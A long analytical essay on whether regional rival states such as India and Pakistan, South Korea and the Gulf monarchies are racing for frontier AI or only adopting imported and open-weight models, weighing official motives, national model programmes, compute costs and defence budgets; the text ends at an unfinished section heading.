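# Whether regional rivals race for frontier AI or only for imported and open-weight applications

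## Regional rivals and the ways a state can obtain advanced AI

Regional rivals are states outside the US–China pair that plan their armed forces mainly against each other. India and Pakistan are the most populous pair; others include Israel and Iran, Iran and the Arab states of the Gulf, and the two Koreas. All of these states are acquiring AI for their armed forces. It is unclear whether they are racing to build frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given date) or only to use models and weapons from abroad.

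Whether regional rivals race for frontier AI affects which states would have to join any arrangement over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. If only American and Chinese developers can build AGI, an agreement between Washington and Beijing might be enough to govern its development. Threats between them might also be enough, as in the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them. If India or Israel could train a frontier model alone, an arrangement between two governments would be incomplete. Regional rivals also have reason to worry about less advanced AI. An Indian targeting system, for example, could concern Pakistan's generals even if its model were far behind the frontier. oiip, an Austrian foreign-policy institute, therefore describes two competitions,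 while most commentary describes only one. It thinks that only the competition between the United States and China is a race in which the first to finish wins.

### From chip to battlefield

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to turn an input such as a question or a camera image into an output. During training, chips process an enormous body of text, images or code and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. This requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre with enough power and cooling. Such computing capacity is known as compute.

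*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a South Korean model called A.X K1. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the 519-billion-parameter model from scratch with state support. The consortium started with 1,024 chips from the American company Nvidia, increased that to 1,536, and trained the model for about 73 days on some ten trillion tokens (fragments of words). The project was substantial but still fell well short of frontier training, which means developing one of the world's most capable models from scratch, including all the experiments before the final run.

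According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come after the main training run, from "post-training". This includes refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. So an army with few chips may get less out of a model than one with many, even if both have the same weights.

The developer then chooses how to release the model. A closed model stays on servers the developer controls, and customers query it over a network. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model. A.X K1 is open-weight, and its licence permits free use and modification. North Korean engineers with the necessary hardware could therefore, in principle, run a model that the South Korean government helped to pay for.

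A general model is not much use to a soldier on its own. Engineers usually fine-tune it first, training it further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task. Fine-tuning can improve a model considerably. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, into a translator of confidential documents that beats Meta's Llama Scout. Engineers then build the application, the system around the model that feeds it data and shows its output to somebody who can act on it.

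In October 2026, the headquarters that serves all three of India's armed services signed a memorandum with Sarvam, an Indian AI company, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). Sarvam's defence division is to build applications on the company's foundation models. The ministry's priorities include decision support, target acquisition and merging data between sensors and weapons. Because a memorandum is a statement of intent and the account comes from Sarvam, it is little evidence of what Indian units can do today.

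The location of inference (running a trained model) matters in war. An intelligence officer at headquarters can query a distant data centre, but a drone at the front often can't because the enemy jams its radio link. Its model therefore has to be small enough to run on board. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, cautions against overstating the autonomy of drones in Ukraine, where AI mostly helps pilots lock onto targets and get around jamming. Models for these tasks can be far less capable than frontier models.

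### Four ways to obtain AI

A state can train its own model, but competing at the frontier takes compute, data, talent and capital, and CNAS finds that only a handful of countries have all four. Nobody can take the finished weights away from the state that trained them, but its chip supply is less secure because Washington can block sales. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index. According to the index, it is hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. In 2025 Washington required a licence to sell one Nvidia chip to China and later reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

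Training a model at home is also much easier than training a frontier model. In its August 2026 update, CNAS placed every government-backed model trained from scratch far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter count is a crude measure of ability, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference.

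Most governments with a model project adapt open weights, at least among those that disclose what they built on. The state needs enough hardware to fine-tune and run the model, some data of its own and a competent team. Open weights are very attractive to an army under embargo because the developer loses control of them once they are released. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns developers that they cannot revise their training choices after release, and that versions become hard to trace as they spread.

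A developer can decline to release its next model. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that name their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama family, yet Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, judged the company's later Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* points out that if Meta continues to withhold new models, many of these projects will have to look elsewhere for their next base. A government in that position can keep using the model it has, but that model will become outdated. Chatham House therefore counts reliance on Llama or the Chinese DeepSeek models as a possible dependence too, even though they are free to download.

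Subscribing to a closed model requires much less. A state needs only a budget, a network connection and a willing supplier to use some of the strongest models on the market, but this route gives it the least control over its access. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) observe in *The AI Divide* (*Foreign Affairs*) that states cannot stockpile AI capabilities as they do weapons or fuel, because each query to a frontier system needs live access to infrastructure controlled by a few American firms and, ultimately, the US government. Hosting a foreign model in a domestic data centre helps somewhat, but the model soon falls behind without updates from the provider.

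Companies and governments have both cut off access to AI services. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after finding evidence that supported parts of a press report on mass surveillance of Palestinians (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

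Finally, a state can buy a finished weapon or software system with the AI already built in. It needs money, trained operators and a willing seller, but hardly any AI engineers. The buyer keeps the system if relations with the seller sour, but the system still needs spare parts and software updates. Bego reports that several European governments have worried since 2025 that Washington could effectively disable their F-35 fighters by withholding software and maintenance support. Buying can also help a state start making its own systems, because a purchase sometimes includes a transfer of technology, as the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, notes of drone imports in the Middle East (IISS, 2026).

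### The rivals and their suppliers

India and Pakistan dispute Kashmir. India has long bought arms from Russia, the United States and others, and now wants more of them made domestically. It also relies on foreign partners for AI. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, describes an Indian national supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates will pay for. It will use chips from the American firm Cerebras and operate under Indian data rules. Pakistan's arms suppliers are mainly Chinese and Turkish. *Cash-strapped Pakistan’s jet, missile display exposes reliance on China, Turkey* (2026), from the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, lists J-10 fighters and Wing Loong drones from China and Akinci drones from Turkey.

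Israel and Iran are enemies over Iran's nuclear programme and the armed groups it supports. Israel combines its own targeting software with American commercial technology, and Microsoft has acknowledged providing the Israeli military with cloud storage and AI translation, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. Iran builds its own attack drones and has supplied them to Russia. It also says it has AI-guided missiles, but this has not been independently verified, according to an IISS summary republished as *Tecnologías militares basadas en IA en Oriente Medio*.

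Iran and the Gulf monarchies compete over influence and the security of the waterway between them. The monarchies buy American computing on a large scale. Belbagi, in *War at the speed of AI*, cites 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips for Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, and a 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco as partners. The Emirates have also invested in Israeli and American weapons companies.

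The two Koreas never signed a peace treaty. South Korea trains its own models, including A.X K1, on American chips. Far less is public about North Korea's AI. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, relays warnings from US intelligence agencies that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are cooperating more closely. This suggests where North Korea would look for help but does not establish what AI it has received.

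### Two powers or many

Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that the United States and China will control the future of AI. They say the two countries have 70 percent of the top machine-learning researchers and 90 percent of the world's computing power. They expect this lead to grow, because compute yields better models, which bring in users and the revenue to buy more compute. They name India among the states that lack the scale to build frontier systems on their own. The 90 percent figure may be somewhat high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to place 72 percent of the AI compute shipped since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves nearly a fifth for everyone else. Divided among all the other countries, that share does not obviously make any of them a third competitor. Brookings likewise concludes that no middle power can match either country across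 the whole chain from chips to applications.

The opposing view is that fear and military money are making the field multipolar. Bego, who makes this case at greatest length, argues that governments no longer trust foreign suppliers and so pursue sovereign AI, the effort to control some or all of the chips, data centres, data and models they depend on. On this account, defence budgets give young domestic firms a first customer, as Pentagon contracts once did for Silicon Valley, and combat experience gives countries such as Israel something to sell. CNAS counted one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, across 67 countries, with India hosting the most and Pakistan a first-time entrant. South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable South Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese. But the CNAS total weights a national supercomputer and a small language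 model equally, and 40 percent of the countries in the index have only one project.

The two camps are closer than their headlines suggest. Bego accepts that the United States and China remain firmly ahead at the frontier, and divides the AI race into reaching the frontier, spreading AI through the economy, and finding applications for it. Smaller states are better placed in the last two, and Bego expects attention to move there, especially if investors tire of paying for frontier models. Winter-Levy and Leicht acknowledge that the success of any middle-power strategy depends above all on how much frontier capabilities matter compared with the second best. If a model a year behind does nearly everything an army needs, the two-power view can be correct about who trains the best models and still be a poor guide to a war between India and Pakistan. Bego's paper can't settle whether such a model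 would be enough, because it covers neither AI's usefulness in battle nor AGI.

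## What would count as a race for frontier AI, and which regional states meet the test

Two states are in a race only when they want the same thing, each cares about its position relative to the other, and each speeds up because the other has. Before 1914, Britain and Germany both wanted battleships, each navy measured itself against the other, and new German building programmes led to larger British ones. Ministers and journalists, however, apply the word "race" to almost any funded national AI programme.

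Accounts of a regional AI race often describe parallel modernisation. Pakistan's army has reason to replace old drones with ones that recognise targets even if India buys none, because armies everywhere are doing so. A good check is to ask what one side would do if the other stopped. If it would carry on much as before, the two are modernising in parallel, and an arms agreement between them would change little.

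Governments also buy AI for prestige. They care about rank in that case, but they want to impress voters, investors and foreign ministers, and a launch ceremony may do that even if hardly anyone uses the model afterwards.

Industrial policy is harder to separate from a race because its aims are often competitive. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024), a collection of essays on national AI policies, found that governments use these policies to gain geopolitical leverage and economic competitiveness while talking vaguely of social good. Still, two countries can both end up with profitable AI companies, which may even trade with each other, whereas two hostile air forces can't both have the better air defences.

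### Frontier, diffusion and application

Bego describes three races: towards the frontier, towards diffusion through the economy, and towards application. These are mainly about who will win market share, so Bego's "race" means something close to commercial competition. The stricter definition gives a different result for each.

At the frontier, relative position matters almost by definition, since only a few models can be among the best at any moment. The United States and China plausibly meet all the conditions. A regional pair would meet them only if both states had frontier projects and each pushed the other to advance. If only one has such a project, it may be trying to catch up with someone else, but not with its neighbour.

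The spread of AI applications barely qualifies as a race. The Indian and Pakistani governments both want AI in their countries' clinics and banks, and each would want it whatever the other did. An Indian clinic loses nothing when a Pakistani one gets a better chatbot. Relative position matters only in the long run, because economic growth pays for armies.

A regional race is most likely in military applications, because hostile armies often want the same thing, while commercial firms in different countries mostly look for different niches. A drone that can find its target despite jamming is worth more if the enemy can't counter it, and the enemy has every reason to look for a way to do so. In the case Bego describes, India's high-tech systems seemed to many observers to underperform in its recent clash with Pakistan. Partly for that reason, and partly from worry about dependence on foreign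 suppliers, New Delhi launched a technology fund in 2025 and expanded iDEX, a scheme that supports defence start-ups. This would be a race if Pakistan then spent more or bought sooner because of the Indian effort, but without evidence of that, the episode shows only a state learning from a disappointing fight.

Most of the states below train modest models and also deploy foreign ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* therefore simplifies a little when it presents governments with a choice between joining the expensive race to train the best models and concentrating on deployment.

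### What a frontier race would look like from outside

Outsiders can't observe a government's intentions directly, but a state racing for the frontier should leave four kinds of evidence.

A state racing for frontier AI should be training models from scratch. A ministry that fine-tunes Llama may get something very useful, but Meta has largely determined how capable the result can be. The state should also control the compute. Having a data centre on its own soil isn't enough, since an American company can run it with chips that need an American export licence.

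A state racing for frontier AI should increase its spending as the best foreign models improve. Such increases are better evidence of a race than a large budget alone, because a state that spends a fixed sum falls further behind as the frontier advances.

The final criterion is that officials should name a regional rival when they explain why they need the model. Training, compute and money can show that a state is pursuing frontier AI, but not whom it is trying to beat. A country whose minister justifies a national model by pointing to OpenAI or DeepSeek is competing with those companies or trying to depend on them less.

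Officials' stated reasons are the weakest of these signs when taken alone, because officials may hide a military motive or invoke an enemy to get budgets passed. It would be more convincing if one state's spending jumped shortly after its rival's breakthrough, and the rival's spending then jumped in response. Nobody has documented such a sequence for frontier training in any of the regional pairs considered here, although the public record is thin for several of them.

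### South Korea

South Korea comes closest to meeting the test. In 2025 its science ministry started a knockout competition to develop a national foundation model, a general model that others can build on. The original goal was to reach about 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

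Five teams entered. Two were eliminated in January 2026, the start-up Motif Technologies joined, and in August the ministry kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. SK Telecom's entry, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1 (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). The state lends the teams chips. An official put the rental value at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team for six months (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*).

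The August result is hard to reconcile with a pure race for capability. The ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of model performance. That placed it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). The three survivors scored 37, 35 and 31 (Lee 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100 and the judgements of experts and users for the rest, and the ministry said that Motif had done worse on usability. A government that wanted the most capable model above all would probably have kept Motif. This one also wanted models that Korean companies and public bodies would use, a reasonable aim for industrial policy.

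A newer programme looks more like a race. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a separate frontier project, starting in March 2027. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. Participating companies must match the state's money. At a parliamentary hearing in October, a lawmaker put the whole project at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the same hearing that the existing competition gives each company about 1,000 chips and that the legal form of the new investment was still undecided.

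The wider budget is growing too. President Lee Jae Myung's plan for 2027 has 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for AI, chips and data centres, in addition to the 4.7 trillion for a Korean model, according to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, written the day after parliament's 2 December session, gives a lower figure for AI next year of 9.4 trillion won, which probably covers fewer programmes. Korean companies and academics responded by asking the government to become an early customer for domestic AI, which is again an industrial policy argument.

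South Korean spending responds to advances at the frontier. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said that global competition had entered a completely different phase since April 2026, when a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared. In an interview transcript by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu says that handing out 1,000 chips at a time would not let Korean developers keep up. But Ryu also calls it unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. The frontier project's goal is a model close to China's best open ones, which is somewhat below the frontier.

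South Korea doesn't fully control its compute either. SK Telecom bought the chips for A.X K1 itself, according to CNAS, so no foreign cloud company can switch them off. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip company. But the government is turning to Nvidia again for the frontier project.

Officials do not mention North Korea in the reasons they have given. Ryu calls a competitive model a national security and strategic asset, and Bae has cited cybersecurity threats and problems facing humanity. Ryu measures progress by South Korea's standing as one of the world's three leading AI powers. They may well have the North in mind, and a science ministry would not necessarily say so. By their stated reasons, though, Seoul is chasing American and Chinese developers that are not racing it in return, since OpenAI and DeepSeek would hardly slow down if A.X K2 did not exist.

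It is also unclear whether the chase has an end. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the original competition was meant to produce a frontier model by the standards of the time, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The 2027 project's target could become outdated too.

### India

India spreads its effort over many more projects, and its models are far smaller. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024. By early 2026 the mission's compute facility had 38,000 chips, all from American suppliers, according to Joshi. That is nearly four times the number South Korea wants for its frontier project, but the count overstates India's relative strength. The Korean order is for a newer generation of chip and would serve a single concentrated effort, while India's facility supports many users.

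In November 2026 the mission released two sets of models, described in IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Soket AI's EKA-1 works in English and all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. It is meant for mathematics, code and reasoning, and Soket's chief executive says the company tailored it to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity. ZenteiQ's Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B are small enough to run on a mobile phone, and their advertised uses include defence work in places with poor connections or sensitive data. According to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models that can run in airgapped* (2026), both companies' models can run on computers with no link to an outside network.

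EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters, according to Telecompaper's *India's Soket AI raises USD 27 million to develop AI foundation models*. That is less than a hundredth the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and about a twenty-sixth the size of A.X K2. Parameter count is a crude measure, but no frontier developer builds its best model at this scale.

Chariot-1, a language model and a speech model, followed later in November. The developer pre-trained both from scratch in India, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, reports that the language model has 11 billion parameters, about four billion of them active at a time, and that the smallest version has 745 million.

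India therefore passes the test of training from scratch but fails the test of spending by a wide margin. Soket announced a $27 million funding round led by the IndiaAI Mission (Evertiq, *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India*, 2026). Calling this "frontier" is generous, because the South Korean government alone plans to put about 130 times as much into one project and doesn't expect to catch the Americans.

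The official reasons mostly concern dependence. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the November models strengthen the country's technological and strategic autonomy. Abhishek Singh, the first chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, told ThePrint that sovereign AI is "as strategic as atomic energy or space" technology. The concern in the article is that the United States and China control the chips, cloud services and models, although the atomic comparison, coming from an Indian official, might suggest a contest with Pakistan. Shrivastava (2026), in *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy*, similarly reads India's February 2026 announcements as a sign that its policymakers now regard AI as a strategic capability in its own right.

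According to Bego, Pakistan influences Indian defence technology, but the schemes Bego describes support defence companies and military products. India may be racing Pakistan in AI applications without its language models playing much part. The armed forces' agreement with Sarvam could blur this distinction, because military applications would then run on a domestic foundation model. Even so, having the military as a customer for a modest model falls some way short of competing to build the best one.

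### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates has enough money to look like a contender. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, according to Joshi. CNAS finds that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in sovereign AI. These totals call for caution because they combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent.

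Much of the hardware is not fully under Emirati control. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. It keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud service. CNAS argues that national data centres of this kind only move a country's dependence on American technology to a different layer.

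Joshi names Falcon, Jais and K2 Think as the Emirates' own models. All three are open-weight and intended partly to promote Arabic culture. They are better evidence of independent ambition than a hosted data centre, since Emirati institutions can keep and alter the weights. However, CNAS also lists the Emirates among the countries with projects built on Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

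Abu Dhabi's recent history also looks more like a search for secure access than a race. It first tried to use both American and Chinese technology. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to the Emirates because of the country's ties to Chinese companies. Abu Dhabi then reduced its reliance on China, brought its security standards closer to Washington's and invested in American firms. Joshi describes these investments as geopolitical insurance. In Joshi's account, Abu Dhabi wants growth after oil and protection from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Joshi does not include competition with Iran among its motives, though its security planners can hardly ignore Iran.

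Saudi Arabia appears to be taking a similar approach to hardware by importing Nvidia chips for Humain. Joshi cites analysts who think national and sector-specific models like India's may become affordable for countries such as Saudi Arabia over the next decade. These would be much more modest than frontier models. It is unclear how capable Saudi Arabia's own models are, and whether it sets its AI budget in response to Iran, the UAE or neither.

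### Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey

For the other four states, the evidence supports only partial answers. A short public record doesn't mean that little is happening, particularly in countries with secretive armed forces. The CNAS index counts only government-backed projects with an explicit national purpose and material public investment, so it would exclude a private Israeli laboratory and miss a secret Iranian programme.

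Bego counts Israel among the places with a growing industry in AI for both civilian and military use, and treats the closeness of its companies and government as a small-scale example for others. That makes Israel a serious competitor in applying AI, but it doesn't establish whether anyone there is training a general model near the frontier. Iran's claim to have AI-guided missiles is even weaker evidence of frontier work, because a missile can recognise a ship with a small, specialised model. A frontier race between the two would require large training projects on both sides and some sign that each was reacting to the other, and the Israeli start-ups and Iranian missiles are not evidence of either.

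Bego groups Pakistan with Brazil and Vietnam as countries with more limited strategies. Such countries may hedge between American and Chinese products, adopt cheap open models, look for niches in the supply chain, or keep only the capabilities most critical to national security at home. If that describes Pakistan correctly, India has no opponent in a frontier race, even if it wanted to race. According to CNAS, Turkey has a programme that funds models for particular sectors, including health and finance. This suggests a focus on applications, though one civilian programme doesn't show everything Turkey is doing.

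### Why train a model that is well behind?

By June 2026 CNAS had counted 21 government-backed projects to train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. All of them are far behind the frontier. They are hard to classify under any definition of a race, because the governments are paying to train models that are worse than ones they could download for free.

They could still be racing but doing it badly, guarding against the loss of foreign models, or seeking a model that works properly in their own languages. A government's disappointments are a fair guide to which of these it is doing. A government that is racing is unhappy when the gap to its rival widens. One that is guarding against a cut-off can accept the gap as long as its hospitals and headquarters would keep working without foreign models. A government serving its own languages will mind most if the model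 writes poorly in a language such as Tamil.

Surveys of sovereign AI find all of these motives, usually more than one at a time. CNAS lists security, the economy, culture and autonomy, and notes that they often overlap. Chatham House says national security is a pressing reason for most countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the United States, China, France, India and Singapore and found that their motives were partly complementary and partly divergent. These surveys rarely mention a regional enemy, but they mostly record what governments say about themselves, so they may overstate the respectable motives.

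Language is much of the reason India builds its own models. Joshi reports that Sarvam's model covers all 22 official languages and that rural patients can use it to get medical advice and book appointments over WhatsApp. Leading foreign models serve many of these people poorly. But language alone is a weak reason to train a model from scratch, since fine-tuning an open-weight model on local data costs a fraction as much, as CNAS points out.

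CNAS says that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign providers. But a state that only wanted a fallback could store a good Chinese or American open model and spend the money on chips. Training from scratch makes more sense if the state wants to secure its ability to make the next model, which means having experienced engineers, cleaned data and companies that know how to run a long training job. South Korea's government seems to think this way. It is keeping the original competition alongside the frontier project partly because abandoning it could damage the skills and companies built up over the past year.

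Some supporters of the insurance argument reject the race outright. Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, argues that India needs to keep its hospitals, courts and farm services running if a price, a licence or an embargo changes, and that it does not need to win the model race to do so. Srinivasan would like at least two credible Indian models by 2030 and fallback systems that have been through real tests. Such a programme could succeed completely even if its models stayed years behind the frontier.

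Joshi's comparison of India and the Emirates supports the same conclusion. India wants AI mainly to raise living standards and reduce inequality, and the Emirates want new sources of growth and influence as oil income falls. Because they want different things, each can supply what the other lacks. The Emirati-funded supercomputer gives India computing power under Indian rules and gives the Emirati company G42 a foothold in a huge market. Joshi calls this managed interdependence. The two countries are not enemies, so their deal is weak evidence of how India would treat Pakistan, but it suggests that India is content to obtain computing power by trade.

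Insurance can turn into a race, however, if the capability a state needs depends on what its enemy has. A translation model doesn't get worse with time, but a model meant to find weaknesses in computer networks before an attacker does has to keep up with the attacker's model. Bae's cybersecurity argument for the South Korean frontier project follows this logic, and it gives Seoul a reason to spend more as the frontier advances, even if it has no wish to lead. American and Chinese models currently define that frontier. A regional race would begin if, say, Pakistan's use of better Chinese models led India to train a much larger model of its own, and Pakistan then moved to a more capable model in response. India justifies its November 2026 models by citing autonomy, languages and offline use, none of which depends on what Pakistan does.

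## Whether only the United States and China can afford frontier training

A government's reasons for building a model can change quickly, for example after a lost war. Its means change more slowly. Many people who doubt that regional states are in the frontier race argue from means: these states couldn't enter it if they wanted to, because only the United States and China can afford frontier training. The argument has four premises:

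1. Frontier training costs tens of billions of dollars a year.
2. Regional states cannot raise that much.
3. Even with the money, they could not get the chips, electricity and researchers.
4. The cost of staying at the frontier rises faster than their budgets can.

A state that overcomes one of these obstacles can still fail at another, and the main obstacle differs from country to country.

### What the leading developers spend

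Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Some of this money pays for running models for customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If Anthropic divides its spending the same way, it spends around $20 billion a year on developing models. A government that wanted a model only for itself could avoid most of the expense of serving customers, so $20 billion to $25 billion is a fairer estimate of the cost of matching a leading developer's research.

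A developer that doesn't serve customers also loses their payments, which help attract the investors who fund the next model. A national laboratory with few foreign users would depend on taxpayers. Even China's six leading AI firms combined earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

The other common measure is the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American one costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Estimates vary partly because some count only the servers' power and others count the whole site's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power.

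A state that spent $38 billion on one gigawatt of capacity would have about as much as OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025, when that work took half of the company's roughly 1.9 gigawatts. It would still have less capacity than a leading developer has today.

### Why the price of one training run is misleading

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a model that rivalled OpenAI's on some tests. DeepSeek had put the rental value of the chips for the final training run of V3, the model on which the new one was built, at about $5.6 million, and had said that this left out earlier research and experiments. Many commentators quoted the figure and concluded that frontier AI had become cheap.

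Estimates that count only the final training run usually leave out most of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese developers disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of it at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

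If DeepSeek's share fell within that range, a $5.6 million run would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research compute, before salaries. That is still very little by American standards, but up to about ten times the widely cited $5.6 million.

The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of the final runs from estimates of the computation involved, chip efficiency and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A single video model makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's training total, and without that model family MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

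If latecomers can skip experiments because the leaders have already found out what works, they should spend a larger share of their money on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does and Z.ai doesn't, so three companies are too few to show whether latecomers can skip experiments. Both MiniMax and Z.ai still spent over three-quarters of their research compute on something other than a final run.

The sums themselves are striking, though. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million. Pakistan could afford either.

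### Five defence budgets

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute publishes estimates of what countries spend on their armed forces. Its figures for 2024, rounded, give a sense of scale:

| State | Military spending, 2024 | $38 billion for one gigawatt, as a share | $40 billion for a year at Anthropic's pace, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $86 billion | 44% | 47% |
| Saudi Arabia | $80 billion | 48% | 50% |
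| South Korea | $48 billion | 79% | 83% |
| Israel | $47 billion | 81% | 85% |
| Pakistan | $10 billion | 380% | 400% |

Anthropic's spending includes rent on other companies' data centres, so adding the two figures would count some costs twice. Budgets have changed since 2024, but even a 25% rise would make little difference.

No army could give up this much of its budget, but governments also fund national priorities from outside the defence budget. India's economy produces roughly $4 trillion a year, so a gigawatt would cost about 1 percent of one year's output, which would be painful but possible. For Pakistan, a gigawatt would cost as much as nearly four years of military spending.

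Current AI budgets are much smaller. India approved about $1.2 billion for the IndiaAI Mission over five years, and Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about eleven days. At $38 billion per gigawatt, South Korea's 2027 AI budget, about $7 billion on the lower count, would pay for less than a fifth of a gigawatt. Its whole frontier project, including private money, would pay for about a third. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity in October 2026, which would cost up to about $3.2 billion at the same rate (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Israel is harder to compare because private companies and a secretive military do much of its AI work.

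### Other people's money and other people's machines

The Gulf states are the clearest exception to the claim that regional states can't afford frontier training. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since 2024, enough to cover almost four one-gigawatt data centres. Even a third of that would pay for one, so a lack of money isn't keeping the Emirates from the frontier, and the same is probably true of Saudi Arabia.

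Wealth funds can also invest in someone else's frontier project. GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 (GIC, 2026). Such a stake brings in profits if the company does well, but it doesn't ordinarily give the investor's government the model weights or a say over who may use them.

Several states could pool their money. Four governments each paying $5 billion a year would roughly match what Anthropic appears to spend on research. Rivals such as India and Pakistan are very unlikely to share a model, so each pool would have to consist of friendly states, which would still need to agree on where the chips go and who holds the weights. The Emirati-funded supercomputer in India is a modest example of such cooperation.

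Renting is more promising, because the leading developers do it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer that rents avoids paying the $38 billion up front. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, with construction and servers spread over their working lives. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

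A landlord would add a profit margin, but $8.5 billion is about a tenth of India's military spending and less than a fifth of South Korea's or Israel's. All three could probably rent a gigawatt if they made it a high enough priority. The claim that regional states can't raise the money is therefore true of Pakistan but false of the Gulf states. The rest are limited mostly by their priorities.

### Being allowed to buy, and owning what one hosts

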